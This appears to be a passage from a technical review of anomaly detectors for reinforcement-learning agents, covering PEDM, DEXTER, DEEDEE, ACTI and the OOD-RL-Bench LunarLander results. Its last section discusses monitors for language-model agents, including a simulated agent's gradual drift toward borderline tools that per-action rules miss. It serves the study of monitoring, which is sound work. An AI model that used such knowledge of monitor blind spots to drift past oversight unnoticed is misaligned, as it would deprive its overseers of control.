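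### Errors of a learned dynamics model

Danesh and Fern trained networks to predict an agent's next observation from all its earlier ones, using 10,000 normal trajectories for each of seven simulated tasks. The anomaly score is the average distance between the actual observation and 40 predictions, eight from each of five networks. Averaged over four kinds of prediction model, the AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 across tasks for sensor faults, but only from 0.77 to 0.83 for changes in the dynamics, such as wind or stronger gravity.

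One-step predictions also did poorly on a slowly drifting sensor, probably because each prediction started from readings that already contained most of the drift. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped, but the detector has to wait that long before it can compare the prediction with the outcome.

In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which also takes the agent's action into account. Several networks each draw a number of possible next states, and the score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest of them:

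$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \right\rVert^2,$$

where $m$ numbers the networks and $k$ the draws. Because of the minimum, a step gets a low score if it matches any one of the predicted outcomes. This is useful when the same action can normally lead to quite different results.

### Features of a window

A fault can be hard to detect from single steps. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dust on a robot's camera lens, which causes a series of similar errors instead of independent ones. In the paper's experiments, the agents' observations were noisy from the start, and the fault changed only how the noise was correlated over time, not its size.

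DEXTER takes the last ten values of each state variable and computes hundreds of features, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values. It passes these features to an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. An unusual point ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one, so a short path through the trees means a high anomaly score. DEXTER averages this score over the state variables.

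In the simplest experiment, the observations were pure noise, and the anomaly was that each value became correlated with the previous one. DEXTER detected this with an AUROC of 0.89, while PEDM scored 0.51, hardly better than guessing. But PEDM was much better at detecting severe faults with an immediate effect. When Nasvytis and colleagues added strong noise to the actions in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, PEDM scored 0.98 and DEXTER 0.55.

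A second version, DEXTER+C, adds up the scores with CUSUM and sets its threshold from the highest total in each normal episode, aiming for false alarms in 1% of episodes. This is the right kind of limit for an episode, but the published pseudocode mistakenly resets the running total to zero whenever it would become negative during monitoring but not when setting the threshold. Totals therefore tend to climb higher in monitoring than in calibration. If the scores were independent, this would roughly double the false alarm rate over a long episode, to 2%.

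### DEEDEE and its kernel

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's hundreds of features with two. One is the mean of the window. The other uses a Gaussian kernel, and the abstract describes it as a similarity to a summary of the training data, which would make it resemble a two-sample statistic such as the MMD. In the algorithm itself, however, the kernel compares the last value in a window of $w$ steps with the other values in the same window:

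$$k = c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant. This measures how far the latest value departs from the recent ones. The training data come in only when an isolation forest judges whether the two features are unusual, so the resemblance to the MMD is slight.

DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 of 24 experiments with correlated noise and tied in one. It trained in about 2 seconds, while DEXTER took 20 minutes. Like DEXTER, it detected some severe faults poorly. For strong action noise in Reacher, a simulated robot arm, its AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.99 for PEDM.

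### One lander, eight detectors, nine faults

OOD-RL-Bench, a July 2026 benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, compares detectors on a common set of faults. Its first results come from a single trained agent in LunarLander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft with three engines. The state is eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. The researchers fitted each detector to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps, then tested it on 20 runs for each of nine faults. Every fault began a third of the way through the run.

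The table gives averages over the nine faults. The false positive rate is the share of clean steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. Delay is measured at each detector's own threshold, and a run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the time left after the fault began.

| Detector | What raises the score | AUROC | False positive rate | Delay |
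|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics in a recent window | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
| Kernel density | A state that is rare in normal runs | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Different predictions from several networks | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the state | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
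| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average state, scaled by the covariance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Similar stretches of trajectory moving apart | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from a reference value | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 |

PEDM ranked the steps best but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in a held-out set of normal steps, while most other detectors used a high percentile. The delays therefore partly reflect how many false alarms each threshold allows, so they do not show that PEDM is inherently slow.

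No detector was best at everything, as the results for each fault show.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 |
| Readings dropping to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 1 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Larger movement at every step | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
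| Engine command stuck | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Movement growing gradually larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Larger movement only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

Delayed observations are hard to detect because each is a real state from up to ten steps earlier, so it looks normal by itself. A fault tied to the main engine affects only the steps that use that engine. For this fault, PEDM had the best AUROC but did not raise an alarm in any of the 20 runs. CUSUM was the fastest, with an average delay of 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, no better than chance at telling faulty steps from clean ones. Such a detector will still raise an alarm eventually, so a short delay is not evidence of detection.

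These figures also depend on how severe the researchers made each fault. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when every movement was 15% larger than normal and 0.927 when movements were 120% larger.

### Comparing the same time steps

A lander near the ground behaves differently from one high above it, so anomaly scores can rise or fall during a normal run. Many studies label a run's steps as normal before a fault and faulty after it. A detector whose score simply rises with time gets a high AUROC on these labels even if it does not respond to the fault. Danesh and Fern, Nasvytis and colleagues, and Aljaafari and colleagues all labeled steps this way. They started the faults at random times, but later steps were still more likely to be faulty, so their results may partly reflect this drift.

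Mittag and colleagues remove the effect by pairing each faulty run with a clean run that uses the same random seed. They compare the faulty run's scores after the fault begins with the clean run's scores at the same time steps. Both tables report AUROCs from this comparison.

Comparing early and late steps within each faulty run gave the Lyapunov detector an average AUROC of 0.901, which fell to 0.539 when the clean twins were used for comparison. PEDM fell much less, from 0.935 to 0.874. The Lyapunov detector still reached 0.812 on runs without any fault when their later steps were labelled as faulty. Drift can also hide a fault. The kernel density detector's AUROC on the fault-free runs was only 0.376, because its anomaly scores tend to fall as a normal run goes on.

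A deployed agent has no matching anomaly-free run to serve as a baseline, so an operator can instead compare each anomaly score with the usual scores at that time step in earlier normal runs, much as Greenberg and Mannor do with rewards.

### Six tasks and ten agents each

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew's *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended the comparison in November to 15 detectors and six tasks. They trained ten agents per task and counted each agent as one data point, because runs by the same agent share its policy and the detectors fitted to it. Eight of the 15 detectors significantly separated early steps from late ones in runs without a fault.

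ACTI, the new detector in this study, uses a forward network to predict the next state and a backward network to reconstruct the previous one. It compares the two fits, measures how far the result is from its normal value at that time step, and averages over the last 20 steps. On four faults that worked in all six tasks, it had an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. But a version without the backward network had about the same AUROC and raised alarms two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend that version. Most of the improvement came from the averaging, which raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 on faults of medium severity and delayed alarms by four steps.

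The study also shows that a weak evaluation can overstate an improvement. Giving the detector the agent's actions seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09 in a pilot with one agent and no clean twins, but the gain was only 0.01 in the full experiment.

Delayed observations were still hard to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.68 for ACTI in the two tasks where the researchers could test them. Each detector raised an alarm on between 4.2% and 5.1% of clean steps. This is close to the intended 5%, but it means roughly 50 false alarms in a normal run of 1,000 steps.

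### A guarantee of detection

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) claims a stronger guarantee. Its detector uses five autoencoders to reconstruct each new state, given the previous state. The threshold is the $\delta$-quantile of the reconstruction errors from normal steps, and the detector raises an alarm if none of the five errors for a new step falls below it. According to the paper, this guarantees that the detector catches a share $1-\delta$ of abnormal steps.

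Normal steps alone cannot support such a guarantee, because they contain no information about how large the errors will be after a fault. It also requires assuming that faults do not make errors smaller. Even then, the guarantee is of little use, because catching 95% of abnormal steps requires setting $\delta$ to 0.05, which makes the threshold an error that 95% of normal steps exceed. With a single autoencoder, the detector would raise an alarm at nearly every normal step. Requiring all five errors to be large reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more faults. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate.

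The same sorting method can limit false alarms if normal steps are exchangeable, but consecutive steps of a trajectory generally are not. The detector ranked steps fairly well, with an AUROC for altered environments between 0.73 and 0.81 on four simulated tasks, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM.

### Language-model agents

Recent work applies similar ideas to agents that use a language model to choose actions, such as searching a database or running a program. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compares groups of recorded trajectories from household tasks, science experiments, online shopping and other sources. It reduces each trajectory to a simpler description and estimates the Wasserstein distance between groups, which is the minimum average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. The estimate separated 33 of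 52 pairs of groups, including most pairs that differed in environment, type of instruction or who carried out the task.

Other methods compare an agent with its own past behavior. *Agent Drift* (2026) simulates 847 business workflows, each involving several agents, and uses the first 20 interactions of each as the baseline for the rest. This baseline could produce the same false signal as score drift in LunarLander, because the later stages of preparing a report normally require different tools from the first. Comparing each stage with the same stage of other workflows would avoid this.

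*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) uses a drift score to monitor a gradual change in which no single action breaks a rule. After 50 normal steps, the simulated agent slowly moved from safe tools towards borderline ones. The score passed its threshold about 126 steps later, when the probability of choosing a borderline tool had risen from 20% to about 55%. The rules that check individual actions never triggered. The experiment used a simple program in place of the language model, so it does not show how the score behaves with a real model's more variable choices.

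An agent's outputs may stay the same while its reasoning changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that KS tests on outputs would miss such a change, and proposes converting the agent's written reasoning into vectors and monitoring their distribution. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the paper treats a large shift as a reason for human review, not proof of a fault.

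Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so some variation is normal. When a developer replaces the model inside an agent, *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) counts a change in behaviour as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the original agent. The new agent must stay within that variation on every measured dimension, so adding dimensions makes a false alarm more likely unless the tester corrects for it.

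*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses a true two-sample test to check whether two online services run the same model. It sends one prompt to both services many times, asks for a single token (a word or part of a word), and records the log-probabilities each service returns for the most likely tokens. The statistic is the average absolute difference between the two services' mean log-probabilities. A permutation test gives the p-value, which is valid if the requests are independent and each service stays the same during sampling. The test can reveal that the model behind an agent has changed, but a single token gives no information about the agent's behavior over a whole trajectory.
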